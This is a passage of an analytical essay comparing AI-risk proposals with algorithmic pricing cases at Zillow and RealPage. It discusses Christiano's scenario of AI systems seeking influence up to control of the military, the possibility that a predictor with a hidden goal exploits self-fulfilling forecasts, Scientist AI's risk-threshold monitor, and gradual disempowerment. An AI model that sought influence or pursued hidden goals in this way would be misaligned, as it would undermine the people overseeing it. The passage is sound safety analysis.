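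The second part of the essay concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano imagines that they might at first give apparently reasonable policy recommendations so that people consult them more. RealPage also tried to increase acceptance, but it was a company trying to sell a product. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the comments that a press article had taken "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano agreed that this was a mistake and gave control of the military as a central example of what he meant.

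Shulman also doubted that the gradual stage would last, because people with fairly reliable AI would use it to reverse the damage. Zillow's case gives his view some support, since the company stopped buying homes within months of its largest purchases. But rent software took much longer to change, perhaps because tenants, rather than the landlords who used it, paid the higher rents.

### Scientist AI

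Bengio and colleagues propose a more precisely specified adviser, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. The design keeps the intelligence, restricts the system's actions to giving probabilities, and tries to eliminate goals. In training, the system would adjust its parameters to fit a fixed set of data and would never receive a reward for changing the world.

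Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal that a system's answers affect the world because users act on them, and that several different predictions might each come true if announced. In the earlier model of house prices, for example, if people give an estimate only partial weight, the only estimate that comes true is the price at which the house would have sold anyway. If they follow it completely, any estimate comes true, so a perfectly accurate system could still choose the price. A system with a hidden goal could use this freedom to pursue that goal.

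The main proposed remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. For the house, the correct answer is the price it would sell for without any estimate, however much weight people would give one. Sales records don't contain this baseline price, so the system would have to infer it from its theories of cause and effect. If it could do that reliably, it would solve a problem that neither Zillow nor RealPage's customers could solve with their own records.

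They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding in new observations. A landlord using auto-accept does something close to this, since the leases that result from each rent become data for later recommendations. Together, the landlord and the software persistently pursue revenue, whether or not the software alone counts as an agent. Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, but rents could still drift upward because yesterday's rent is in the landlord's records and becomes part of the next question.

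As a further safeguard, a form of single-decision review, a second copy of the system would estimate the risk of harm from each question or answer and withhold the answer if the risk exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and the system gives 50,000 answers that are each just below it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.9999<sup>50,000</sup>, or more than 99 percent. The safeguard would also need a limit on the total risk.

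*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the proposal into a formal argument that such a system can predict agents and their actions without becoming an agent. Its guarantees cover goals that might arise inside the predictor, but the paper states that they do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system. Zillow's Zestimate illustrates why this limit matters. Updates to it affected listings and sales, according to Fu, Jin and Liu, though nothing suggests that Zillow rewarded the model for moving the market. Training a predictor without such a reward removes a reason for it to seek influence, but people may still rely on its predictions.

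In *AI Safety* (2026), Scientist AI is part of a larger system in which a separate program proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. Forecasts for individual patches could miss the complexity that builds up over thousands of them, but someone could also ask Scientist AI about all the patches together. Similarly, a landlord's software vendor or a regulator could ask what would happen to a city's rents if every landlord accepted the software's recommendations. If people thought to ask such questions, an adviser that answered them well would be good for monitoring the combined effects of many recommendations.

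### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from firms to society. They argue that people could lose their influence over the systems society depends on through incremental steps, without any single breakthrough in AI or any hostile system. If they are right, guaranteeing that no AI has a dangerous goal would not be enough to prevent this.

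The firm cases support part of this, because large totals arose in them without hostile software, but they resemble the scenario less closely in other ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. Zillow was one firm, and its loss was close to a simple sum. Rent software involved many landlords whose prices affected one another, but if the Justice Department is right, RealPage intended much of the result. The scenario also depends on AI replacing human workers across the economy, and none of these firms' tools came close to doing that.

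*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. In the firm cases, people did interrupt the process. Zillow stopped because it was losing its own money. RealPage changed its software after the Justice Department, which had no stake in higher rents, sued it. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a future in which governments might also depend on AI, and we can't infer from these cases whether outsiders would still step in then.
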